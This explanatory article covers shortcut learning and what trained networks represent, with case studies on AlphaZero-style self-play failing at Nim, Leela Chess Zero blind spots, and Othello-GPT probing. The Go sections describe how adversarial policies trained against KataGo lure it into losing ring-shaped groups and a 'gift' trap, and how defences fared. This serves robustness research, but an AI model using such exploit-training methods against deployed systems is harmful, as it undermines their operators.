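# Strong performance without the underlying rule: what learned agents represent and how their goals generalize

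## Rules, shortcuts and what it means to have learned a law

In machine learning, a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to examples instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote out in full. Many of these tasks have a governing regularity, a compact rule that generates the data or determines the best action in every case. In Nim, where two players take turns removing counters from heaps, a short calculation determines who can force a win. A single law of gravitation accounts for the paths of the planets.

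A trained system can perform well without having learned the underlying rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Other systems have found compact rules that nobody gave them. The difference is easy to miss because two systems can agree on every case tested so far and disagree on the next. For a system that acts in the world, the difference also affects which goals it will pursue in situations unlike its training.

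### Networks, training and unfamiliar inputs

Most of these systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a second list b, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice replaces negative numbers with zero, so the layer computes max(0, Wx + b) and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers the network computes internally while processing an input are called activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training is over. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the error. Freeborn (2026) points out in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a network of max(0,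 Wx + b) layers computes a function made of flat pieces joined at their edges, even when the process it imitates is smooth.

Large language models learn by next-token prediction. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that followed. The same method works on other sequences, such as the moves of a game. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards instead of correct answers to copy. Training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. The agent's mapping from situations to actions is its policy. Some agents learn a policy directly, while others also learn how their environment responds to actions. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the latter, describes how they test plans in simulation before acting or use simulated experience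 to improve the policy.

The training distribution is the set of situations that occur in training, together with how often each occurs. Engineers usually hold back a random portion of the data and test the network on it. A good score shows that the network has done more than memorize its training examples, but it shows little about how the network will handle out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those it was trained on.

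In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but guessed at random when the arrangement changed, because it had learned to classify by position. Classifying by shape or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would have fitted the training pictures equally well. The network's inductive bias, its tendency to extend limited data in one way and not another, determined which rule it learned. A convolutional network, whose design makes it treat all parts of an image alike, could not have taken this shortcut.

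### Three ways to get the right answer

A system can succeed by memorizing cases, combining heuristics, or applying a compact rule. Here, a heuristic is a rule that gives the right answer in a limited range of cases and can fail outside it.

Suppose someone drops a stone, with negligible air resistance, and records how far it has fallen every half second for 2 seconds. One program stores the records and answers any question about the distance fallen with the record nearest in time. Another joins neighbouring records with straight lines and extends the last line past 2 seconds. A third uses the law d = 4.9t², where d is the distance in metres and t is the time in seconds.

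| Method | 1 s (recorded) | 1.2 s | 2 s (recorded) | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest record | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 19.6 m | 19.6 m |
| Straight lines | 4.9 m | 7.35 m | 19.6 m | 53.9 m |
| d = 4.9t² | 4.9 m | 7.06 m | 19.6 m | 78.4 m |

All three programs fit the records perfectly, and more data of the same kind would make the difference between them harder to detect. With a record every hundredth of a second, the nearest-record program is never wrong by more than about 10 centimetres within the first 2 seconds, and an examiner who tested it only there would pass it. At 4 seconds it still gives 19.6 metres. The straight-line program's prediction rises from 53.9 to about 58.7 metres, still about 20 metres short of the true distance.

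The law has a limited range too. The 4.9 in it is half the acceleration due to gravity at the Earth's surface. On the Moon the figure is about 0.8, and a stone there falls roughly 13 metres in 4 seconds. Newton's law of gravitation, which researchers have used as a test case for trained networks, covers both places. Freeborn similarly points out that a physicist's knack for catching a ball would probably fail on the Moon, where Newton's laws still hold, and that those laws fail near the speed of light. A claim that a system has found the rule should therefore state the range of cases it applies to.

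Freeborn also offers a way to put the contrast between storing and compressing into numbers. Let L(D) be the number of bits needed to list the data outright, L(H) the number needed to state a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the number needed to fill in whatever the hypothesis leaves open. The hypothesis compresses the data if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

A stored table grows with every new record, but the law of falling bodies fits on one line however many records it covers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the same contrast for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A table of sums modulo a prime p needs p² entries, but a single operation generates them all.

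Compression alone does not pick out the true rule, because a shortcut such as "stars lie on one diagonal and moons on the other" is also a very short hypothesis. Freeborn therefore pairs compression with a robustness test, in which the examiner changes features that should not matter and checks that the answers stay the same.

Collections of heuristics are the hardest of the three to recognise from behaviour alone, because enough of them together can handle a wide range of inputs. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". One internal unit became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Other units responded to other patterns, and the combined effect of these many rough heuristics favoured 158.

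### Five claims that need separate tests

The claim that a network "has a world model" or "knows the rules" can mean several things. The state of an environment is the set of present facts that are enough to determine what can happen next, such as the position of every piece on a board. A world model is an internal representation of that state and of how it changes, though many writers use the term for a representation of the state alone. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term has no precise definition and that the findings are mixed.

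Five claims often run together under these phrases:

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The state can be read from the network | Train a probe, a small classifier or regression, to recover the state from the activations; try the same on the raw input and on an untrained network |
| The network uses that state | Make an intervention: edit the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted |
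| Its update rule is compact | Trace the computation and see whether one mechanism or many separate ones handle the cases |
| Its behaviour obeys the true rules everywhere | Compare its outputs with the rules, including in rare and artificial situations |
| It reuses the rule on new tasks | Set a different task with the same rule behind it |

A probe can perfectly recover a value from a network's internal state even when that value has no effect on the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows this with a small network that takes three numbers and computes three internal values: the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. The output copies the sum of all three. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe will recover the 5 without error, but changing that 5 to 50 leaves the output at 9.

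The same thing happens in networks that weren't built to demonstrate it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in a vision model that counted objects, probes could clearly read the count from the objects' final-layer activations, yet replacing those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the corresponding activations flipped the answer, although probes could recover little of the count from them. So a failed probe, like a successful one, is weak evidence about what the model uses.

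Probes can also learn the task themselves. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) recounts experiments in which probes often did well on labels that carried no linguistic meaning. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, respond with a set of conditions for saying that a network has learned one. The function from the activations to the state must be simple. An equally simple function must not be able to get the state from the raw input, because then the network did not need to compute it. The state must not be that easy to get from the output either, because then the task itself forced the network to represent it. The network must also use the state. The definition leaves out the effects of actions, and a network could meet every condition without containing anything that resembles a law of motion.

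A network that uses a state may not have a compact way of updating it. Li and colleagues mention a network trained on the board game Othello whose activations encode the board, but which relies on a variety of brittle heuristics for its predictions. A compact rule may also be the wrong one, as the example of the stars and moons showed.

Flawless behaviour shows little about how a system works internally. Li and colleagues point out that a programmer could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. In a larger domain, nobody can check every case, so the claim that behaviour always follows the rules rests on a sample of cases or on an argument about how the system works.

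Being able to reuse a rule in other settings is a still stricter requirement. Freeborn trained a small network to add modulo 113, where there are 12,769 possible sums, and it eventually gave near-perfect answers on sums it had not seen in training. Freeborn notes that nothing in this result suggests the network grasps arithmetic beyond that narrow setting.

### Tracking a state and grasping a principle

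*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three levels of understanding. At the conceptual level, a network has a single internal marker for something that appears in many forms. The paper's example is a pattern of activation in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. State-of-the-world understanding connects such concepts into facts, and its dynamic form updates those facts as the situation changes. Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that produces the right answer for a whole class of cases, rather than storing each answer separately.

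The falling stone shows the difference between tracking and principle. Its state at any moment is its height and speed, and a device with a good camera could track that state by reporting both throughout the fall. The principle is that the speed increases by 9.8 metres per second every second, and a device can report heights and speeds indefinitely without containing it.

Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish crystallized from fluid understanding. Crystallized understanding is a mechanism that formed during training and then stayed fixed, while fluid understanding would mean working out a new principle on the spot from a few examples. Under their scheme, a network can therefore grasp a principle that it cannot adapt to anything new, though a stricter critic might refuse to call that grasping. Reporting whether anyone has tested for reuse matters more than choosing the label.

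A network can also contain a compact, correct rule without reliably following it. According to Beckmann and Queloz, language models run many mechanisms of very uneven quality in parallel. They cite work on syllogisms in which researchers located a circuit, a part of the network that does one job, that handled logical form correctly. Other mechanisms, which responded to the plausibility of the content, could override it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument concluding that some apples are institutions than a valid one about apples and fruit.

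### When a heuristic is the better solution

There is a good case that heuristics are often the best solution available to a limited system. The procedure for perfect chess is simple to state: follow every line of play to its end and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. No player or computer can carry it out. Freeborn remarks that grandmasters excel by recognising patterns, and counts this as a real, if tacit, understanding of the game. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) formalises this idea by measuring how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. By that measure, such an observer can learn more than the process that generated the data contains. For example, pins and weak squares are not in the rules of chess, but a player who cannot search the whole game needs to know about both.

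The argument correctly shows that a missing rule doesn't prove poor learning, but it doesn't make the heuristic any safer outside its range. The physicist's way of catching a ball takes little computation and works very well on Earth, but needing little computation doesn't help it work on the Moon.

The complexity of a rule also affects whether a model learns it or memorizes its examples instead. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) measured how long generative models, which produce new examples resembling their training data, took to learn rules of increasing complexity. Harder rules took much longer, but the time at which the models began to memorize their examples hardly changed. If that trend continues, a model of a given size with a given amount of data will memorize its examples before it finds the rule when the rule is complex enough.

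## Strong play without the winning rule: Nim, chess and Go

Nim has a complete winning rule that a person can apply by hand, so we can check whether each move a trained player makes is right. Nobody knows such a rule for chess or Go. Programs that learn by playing against themselves now beat the best humans at both games, yet a program of the same kind chose its Nim moves little better than at random once the board had seven heaps. The strongest Go programs also lose to tricks that an amateur could counter.

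### The winning rule in Nim

On each turn, a player removes one or more counters from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

To see who is winning, write the heap sizes in binary and add each column without carrying. The result is the nim-sum. A column gives 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. Here is the calculation for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

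| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum: 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the nim-sum is zero, the player to move loses against correct play. Any move changes one row of the table, which flips at least one column from even to odd, so it always leaves a nonzero nim-sum. The other player can then always return the nim-sum to zero. If s is the current nim-sum and ⊕ is addition without carrying, the player finds a heap x with a 1 in the leftmost column where s has a 1, and reduces it to x ⊕ s. The new heap is smaller because the leftmost digit that changes goes from 1 to 0. A player who keeps returning the nim-sum to zero eventually takes the last counter, since the empty board has a nim-sum of zero.

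In the position above, only the heap of 9 has a 1 in the eights column, and 9 ⊕ 9 = 0, so the only winning move is to remove that whole heap. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the nim-sum is 11. Since 9 ⊕ 11 = 2, the only winning move is to take 7 counters from the heap of 9, leaving 2. Taking 8 leaves a nim-sum of 3 and loses.

Nim is the standard example of an impartial game, one in which both players have the same moves available. According to the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every finite impartial game in which the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap of some size. A player who can find that size for each part of a larger game can combine the sizes with the nim-sum, though finding them is sometimes very hard.

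### Why part of the board gives no clue

Each digit of the nim-sum is a parity, which records whether a count is odd or even. Changing any one of the counted digits flips the parity.

Suppose someone covers the last heap in the five-heap game, which can hold 0 to 9 counters. The nim-sum of the other four heaps is between 0 and 7, so exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the covered heap cancels it. If all ten sizes are equally likely, the player to move has a one in ten chance of being in a losing position whatever the visible heaps contain, so studying them doesn't help to tell whether the position is lost.

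In chess and Go, unlike in Nim, part of the position can suggest who is winning. A player who sees only half of a chessboard and counts an extra queen there has a useful hint. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, argue that this difference explains why self-play works so well in chess and Go and so badly in Nim. Training improves a network in small steps, and a network that has picked up a rough hint already makes fewer errors than one that has not. In a parity problem like the one in Nim, a rule that uses all but one of the relevant digits can be no better than a guess.

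### How self-play works

DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, starts with the rules of a game and no examples of good play. It combines two learned functions with a search. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, and the value network gives a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. The two networks can share most of their layers.

Before each move, the program runs a number of simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The value network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. At each step, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

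Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations through move a, P(a) is the probability the policy network gives that move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves, and c controls how much the search explores. The search tries moves with a high P(a) early. As it tries a move more often, the second term shrinks and Q(a) counts for more. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search.

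After each batch of games, training moves the policy network's probabilities towards the share of visits that the search gave each move, and the value network's estimates towards the results of the games. The better networks improve the search, which then produces better training data.

The loop can also stall because, early in training, a player in a winning position often blunders and loses, so the program labels the winning position as a loss. Zhou and Riis cite their own earlier experiments, in which a modest share of wrong labels reduced a network learning parity to guessing, even on strings of moderate length.

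### The Nim experiments

Zhou and Riis built an AlphaZero-style program for Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on. They encoded the board as a string with a 1 for each counter still present, a 0 for each one removed, and a −1 between heaps. The network processed this string with an LSTM layer of 128 units, shared by two output layers, one for the move probabilities and one for the value. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and updates an internal memory after each.

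| | Five heaps | Six heaps | Seven heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Simulations per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Value network: correct winner | about 90% | above 60% | about 50% |
| Policy network: best move | well above random | smaller advantage | close to random |

The program's playing strength, measured against earlier versions of itself, rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven, it stopped rising after about 420 rounds of training, although the networks' errors on their training data kept falling. Zhou and Riis conclude that the seven-heap network was memorizing common positions.

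The trained network's 90% on five heaps does not show that it had learned to calculate the nim-sum, because a program that called every position a win would also have scored 90%. Whatever the first four heaps contain, exactly one of the fifth heap's ten possible sizes makes the nim-sum zero, so a tenth of the 3,840 positions are losing for the player to move. On the larger boards, that program would have scored 92.5% and 93.6% over all positions. The network did not give the same answer everywhere, since it correctly judged that taking the heap of 9 wins from the opening position.

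In the five-heap opening, the policy network gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. Removing two counters from the heap of 7 leaves heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, and the winning move is then to take 7 counters from the heap of 9. The policy network instead gave a probability of 97.4% to taking 8, which loses. The search did not correct this mistake even after more than 4 million simulations. The winning move had received one visit after 65,536 simulations and about nine (0.00021% of the total) by the end.

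Zhou and Riis blame the policy network's misplaced confidence. The value network probably misjudged the winning move too, because a single good result would have raised that move's Q and made the search return to it. The value network had correctly rated the position after taking 8 as very bad for the player who took them.

Search sometimes found the winning move when the policy network favored losing ones. With heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the only winning move is to remove the whole heap of 10, but the network's top four choices were all losing moves. Its confidence in them was lower, though, with 47.4% on the first. Search gave the winning move over half of the visits after 65,536 simulations and 99.1% after 4 million.

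In the seven-heap opening, the policy network gave nearly equal probabilities to all moves, and the value network rated every resulting position close to zero. By the nim-sum rule, a player can win by taking 3 from the heap of 9, 7 from the heap of 11 or 11 from the heap of 13. After 4 million simulations, the winning move from the heap of 11 had 1.15% of the visits, and the one from the heap of 13 had 0.65%. Zhou and Riis give no figure for the winning move from the heap of 9 because they mistakenly list it as taking 7.

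### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis use two standards of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the game's normal starting position. An expert plays the best move in every position that legal play can produce. A champion can have large gaps in its knowledge if it can steer the game away from them.

One of their examples is a board with one heap of 2 counters and 100 heaps of a single counter. The winning first move takes both counters from the heap of 2. After that, each player can only remove single counters, so the first player takes the last one, and an agent that has memorized this one move is a champion. If some of the single counters are gone but the heap of 2 remains, the winning move takes two counters from it when the number of single counters is even and one when it is odd, so an expert has to know the parity.

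Playing strength measures something close to championship, and in practice only against the available opponents. The seven-heap program could improve against its own earlier versions while its policy network picked the best move no more often than chance. Riis said in a statement from Queen Mary University of London that "impressive performance alone is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle".

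### Was parity the problem?

The Nim program could have failed because self-play gave it poor data, or because its network could not learn from good data. To find out which, Zhou and Riis replaced only the network, using lookup tables that stored a separate policy and value for each position. On five heaps, the policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the policy network's score. So self-play and search had produced data good enough to learn a much better policy than the network did.

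The value table did no better than the value network, which the explanation based on parity does not predict. Deciding who is winning requires the nim-sum, just as choosing a move does, so by that explanation the table should have had an advantage there too. Zhou and Riis suggest that one number is easier to generalize than a choice among 25 moves. That may be right, but most positions are wins, so the value scores are a poor test of it.

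In their other control, one player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. A player with no counters left to take loses, so the best strategy is to take one counter at a time. The same program learned this within ten rounds of training. For instance, in a position where each side had eight counters left, it gave one player's three single-counter moves a combined probability of 93%.

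This shows that the program worked and that a network could learn from this encoding of the board. It is weaker evidence about parity, because the new game is easier in other ways too. "Take one counter" is the right move in every position, so the policy network's output hardly needs to depend on the heap sizes. A better control would be a game whose best move depends on all of the heaps in a complicated way that does not involve parity.

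### Can neural networks learn Nim at all?

A neural network can contain the winning rule for Nim. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network whose weights were set by hand to calculate the nim-sum of three heaps with up to seven counters each. Of the 512 possible positions, 448 are winning for the player to move, and a check of every line of play confirmed that the network never loses from them.

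The LSTM was also large enough to represent the rule. A recurrent network can keep a running nim-sum as it reads the heaps. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the running nim-sum is 1, 2, 7, 0, then 9. Even with seven heaps, it never needs more than four binary digits, and an LSTM with 128 units can store far more than that. The failure therefore came from training. Zhou and Riis may have made the rule harder to learn by representing the board as a string with a 1 for each counter, because the network had to count each heap and convert the count to binary before it could add anything.

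The experiments also covered a narrow range of methods. Zhou and Riis used the same small architecture for all three board sizes, and adding LSTM layers made training unstable. The program ran 50 to 100 simulations per move in training, against 800 for DeepMind's AlphaZero. After the third move of each game it always played the most-visited move, which limited the range of positions it trained on. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they did not search widely through architectures and settings, and say that they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero-style programs cannot master Nim. They also point out that the order of the heaps does not affect the game, but an LSTM reads the heaps in order and has to learn that the order is irrelevant.

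Other networks have had trouble with Nim. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) tested models on predicting the best move in games with 5 to 15 heaps, and most scored below 20%. Each game was written as the starting heaps followed by the moves so far, so a model had to work out the current heap sizes before it could apply the winning rule, and a low score could come from failing at either step.

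Networks do sometimes learn exact arithmetic rules. Freeborn's network learned addition modulo 113, for example, although it was trained on correct answers and did not have to find them through play. Zhou and Riis themselves cite PonderNet, a network that can vary how long it computes, which reached near-perfect accuracy on parity.

#### Giving the network more to work with

Riis (2024) proves in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* that a restricted class of networks cannot play perfect Nim on boards of every size. These networks have a fixed number of layers, and a fixed number of active inputs is enough to switch on any unit, however many inputs it has. Each unit can therefore be rewritten as a set of small checks that switches the unit on if at least one succeeds. A fixed number of layers of such checks forms an AC⁰ circuit. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰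 circuits of reasonable size cannot compute parity on arbitrarily long inputs.

The proof does not explain the seven-heap result. On a board of fixed size, even these restricted networks can store every answer, given enough units. The restriction also doesn't apply to ordinary networks. Riis states that the theorem is about what a network can represent and implies nothing about what training will find.

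Riis then shows three ways around the limit. The simplest gives the network the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose the heaps are 3, 5 and 6, with a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4. The change is 5 ⊕ 4 = 1. The network only has to find a move that makes the same change, such as reducing the 3 to 2 (3 ⊕ 2 = 1), and doesn't have to compute the nim-sum of the whole board. The heaps are now 2, 4 and 6, and the nim-sum is zero again.

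To test this, Riis trained networks on a million labelled examples with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. A network that saw only the current position rarely restored the nim-sum to zero, while one that also saw the previous position learned to do so. The self-play program failed with far fewer heaps, only seven, but its task was different. Riis's method assumes that the previous nim-sum was zero, so it can't find the first winning move from an arbitrary position. With a single heap of 2, for example, a player who matches changes and otherwise takes one counter will leave the last counter to the opponent and lose. The network also learned from a teacher's correct moves, and Riis leaves open whether self-play could find the method.

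Another way around the limit is to simulate games between very simple players. If both players always take one counter, the number of moves equals the number of counters, so the winner shows whether that number is odd. This gives the last binary digit of the nim-sum. Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 take 25 moves, so the digit is 1. Games between players that take 2, 4 or 8 counters at a time when they can give the remaining digits. In Riis's experiments, networks trained to imitate such players classified positions as won or lost without error. The third method is the running nim-sum. Riis gives a construction for it but no training results.

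These results show that neural networks can learn to play Nim well. However, a standard self-play program with a small network did not discover the nim-sum, and the successful methods relied on people who already knew it.

### Blind spots in chess

In chess, search can make up for many of the policy network's errors. Zhou and Riis tested a highly trained version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on a few difficult positions. In one, White could force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen. The policy network gave a probability of 16% to the sacrifice and 61% to a knight move, but the search found the mate after examining 15 positions, in under a millisecond.

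They also constructed an endgame that works like a small game of Nim. The policy network gave the winning pawn move a probability of 20.7%, compared with 50.4% for a losing one. The value network evaluated both moves correctly, and the search switched to the winning move almost immediately.

In another position, taken from a real game, White had a forced mate in five moves, but Leela did not find it after examining more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis say that a conventional chess engine, which searches all moves more evenly, would typically find it almost instantly. This position doesn't obviously involve parity, so it is evidence of a more general weakness. A search that relies on learned probabilities can neglect a good move if the policy network gives it too low a probability, even though researchers have found signs that Leela's network itself does some looking ahead.

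A few hand-picked positions can't show how common such blind spots are. Leela's results show that it seldom loses to ordinary opponents because of them, but an opponent who knows where they are could steer the game toward them.

### Go: ladders and rings

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening capture and the other keeps extending the group. The resulting zigzag can cross the board, and a single stone on the far side can decide whether the group escapes.

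Ladders are among the first things human beginners learn. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program that preceded AlphaZero, reported that the program came to understand them only much later in its training, after it had picked up many other patterns. This order makes sense for a network that learns from local patterns, because a ladder can depend on a stone far from the fight. AlphaGo Zero did eventually learn ladders, so a program that has not yet learned something may still learn it later.

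#### A winning trick against KataGo

A more serious weakness remained in later programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, a program meant only to beat one particular opponent. The opponent was KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

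The adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, and then to surround the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. KataGo needs to search only about 64 positions per move to play at a superhuman level, but the adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version that searched 4,096, and it could still win when KataGo searched 10 million.

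One author, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the trick without a computer and beat several superhuman Go programs with it. The trick therefore does not depend on fast calculation, and the weakness is not peculiar to KataGo. The adversary generally plays Go poorly, so these results provide little information about KataGo's average strength.

#### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, one of which KataGo's developer had already introduced. From December 2022, some of the program's self-play games started from positions with ring-shaped groups, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. The new versions defended well against the original adversary, but further training produced adversaries that beat them.

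Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary. KataGo learned to beat every earlier adversary, usually in more than 95% of games, but it remained vulnerable to new ones.

| Version of KataGo | Adversary | Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
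|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, same defence | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, same defence | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, same defence | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
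| After nine rounds | New ring attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |

The defences did make the attacks harder. No ring attack on a defended version in the table matched the original 97% win rate, even though some of the defended versions searched far fewer positions. The adversary with the 81% win rate also became much less effective when KataGo searched more. But that adversary used less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program.

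The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might make it hard to follow a ring all the way round. Tseng and colleagues trained a program to professional strength with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Ring attacks still beat it, so the inductive bias of convolutional networks can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause.

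### A missing concept or too few examples?

KataGo's trouble with rings has two plausible explanations. Its network may never have learned a general concept of when a ring-shaped group is in danger, or its training games may have contained too few rings, since a strong program playing a copy of itself has little reason to create them. The explanations are compatible, because a shortage of examples could be why the concept never formed, but they lead to different predictions about the effect of adding examples.

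The nine-round experiment suggests that rarity is not the only problem. If it were, training on a good variety of rings should protect the program against new ones. The experiment came close to testing this, and the protection carried over poorly. The successful attacks used rings of different sizes in different places, with different stones inside. Tseng and colleagues say that these variations look minor to human players and are no harder to defend against. A person who understands why one ring was captured can usually apply the lesson to the next, while KataGo needed new training for each variation.

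This favours the view that KataGo relies on heuristics for judging whether a group is safe, and that extra training adds exceptions to them. KataGo's search applies the capture rule correctly on every line it examines, so it finds the capture once it looks far enough ahead along the right line. The weakness is in its learned judgement of which lines to search and how good the resulting positions are.

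The "gift" attack supports the same conclusion. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under that rule and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift would have gained KataGo nothing even without the rule.

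However, too few examples may still be the explanation. The nine rounds all began from one adversary and its descendants, so the rings in training may have been less varied than the number of games suggests. Nine rounds is also little training compared with the enormous number of ordinary games KataGo has played, and AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late in its training, which shows that a concept can take a long time to learn.

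Five-heap Nim helps a little to separate the two explanations. It has only 3,840 positions, and with the same self-play method, the lookup table did well while the policy network reached only about half its accuracy. Missing examples cannot easily explain that gap. With seven heaps, the explanations are hard to separate, because the program saw only part of a much larger set of positions and there was no lookup table for comparison.

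Win rates alone can't show how well KataGo judges rings in general, because an adversary searches for positions the program still gets wrong. The adversary can win 81% of its games by finding one reliable mistake, even if KataGo judges most rings correctly. A more direct test would train KataGo on rings of certain sizes and shapes, then measure how often it misjudges a random sample of other rings.

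## Reading the board from a network's activations: Othello

Wins and losses can show that a player lacks a rule, but they show little about what it represents internally. Othello has become the standard test case for studying those representations. In 2022, researchers trained a network on lists of Othello moves without showing it a board, then recovered the contents of nearly every square from its activations.

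### Why the list of moves hides the board

Two players, Black and White, place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each square's name is a letter and a number. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps at least one opposing disc in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the trapped discs change colour. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move. Whoever has more discs wins.

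Suppose Black opens with C5. This traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5, so D5 turns black. If White replies with C6, D5 lies between C6 and E4 and turns white again. If White replies with C4, D5 stays black and D4 turns white instead. If Black then plays E3, that move flips one disc after C6 but two after C4.

The move list shows which squares are occupied, since discs never leave the board. The colours are harder to work out. Which discs a move flips depends on the colours already on the board, so adding up a fixed contribution from each move can't give a square's colour. The straightforward way to find the colours is to replay the game in order.

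### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network treats the 60 playable squares like words and learns to predict the next one. Its training data didn't include the rules or the layout of the board, not even the fact that C4 is next to C5, and its training didn't reward winning. Othello-GPT is a transformer, a network that processes a whole sequence at once and uses components called attention heads to carry information between positions in the sequence. It has eight layers with eight heads each, and every layer produces 512 activations for each move in a game.

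On new games, Othello-GPT's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games made illegal choices 5.17% of the time. These error rates leave out any probability the model gives to illegal moves below its top choice. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

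To test for memorization, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, from the training data. The resulting network still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so it can't have been reproducing memorized games. The test stays fairly close to the training data, though, because different openings can lead to the same position.

### How to train a probe

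A linear probe for the board takes five steps:

1. Run the trained network on many games and record its 512 activations, h, after a chosen layer at each move. The network's own weights stay fixed.
2. Replay the same games with an ordinary Othello program and label each square black, white or empty.
3. For each square s, set up a table of weights W_s with one row of 512 numbers per label. Multiplying it by h gives three scores, z = W_s h. The probability of label c is then e^(z_c) divided by the sum of e^z over the three labels.
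4. Adjust W_s to reduce −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label, averaged over the recorded positions.
5. Check how often the most probable label is correct in games that the probe has not seen.

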